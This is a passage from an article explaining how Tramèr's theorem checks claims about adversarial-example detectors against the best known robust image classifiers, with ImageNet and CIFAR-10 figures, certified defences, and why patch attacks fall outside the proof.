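| ImageNet, PGD, 8/255 | 0.2% + 0.3% + 30% | 69.5% | 4/255 | 59.6% |
| ImageNet, PGD, 1/255 | 8.7% + 5.0% + 30% | 56.3% | 0.5/255 | at least 59.6% |

The comparison figure for ImageNet comes from Lorenz and colleagues' own table. It is the result for a large, adversarially trained network under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and that network cannot do worse with a smaller budget.

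The result at 1/255 is therefore unremarkable. But if the detector worked equally well against every attack within 8/255, combining it with a small, ordinarily trained network would give a classifier about 10 points more robust than the large one. More likely, the detection rate holds only for PGD images made without taking the detector into account.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. The results reported for 12 implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time, usually because the designers tested only fixed attacks. For example, the results for a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues implied 75% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.45, compared with 30% for the best classifier. Raghuram and colleagues used an adaptive attack, but Tramèr considers it too weak. The comparison figures are several years old, so new claims should be compared with current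 classifiers.

Results for certified defences, which come with a proof of robustness, fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% with a budget of 8/255. At twice these budgets, the figures were 33% and 32%.

The proof requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two points is never longer than the distance through a third. The number of pixels in an altered patch doesn't satisfy this, so the theorem doesn't cover patch attacks. The theorem can be used to check a claim about images like ScoreAG's shark only if the claim states a distance within which the detector is supposed to work.
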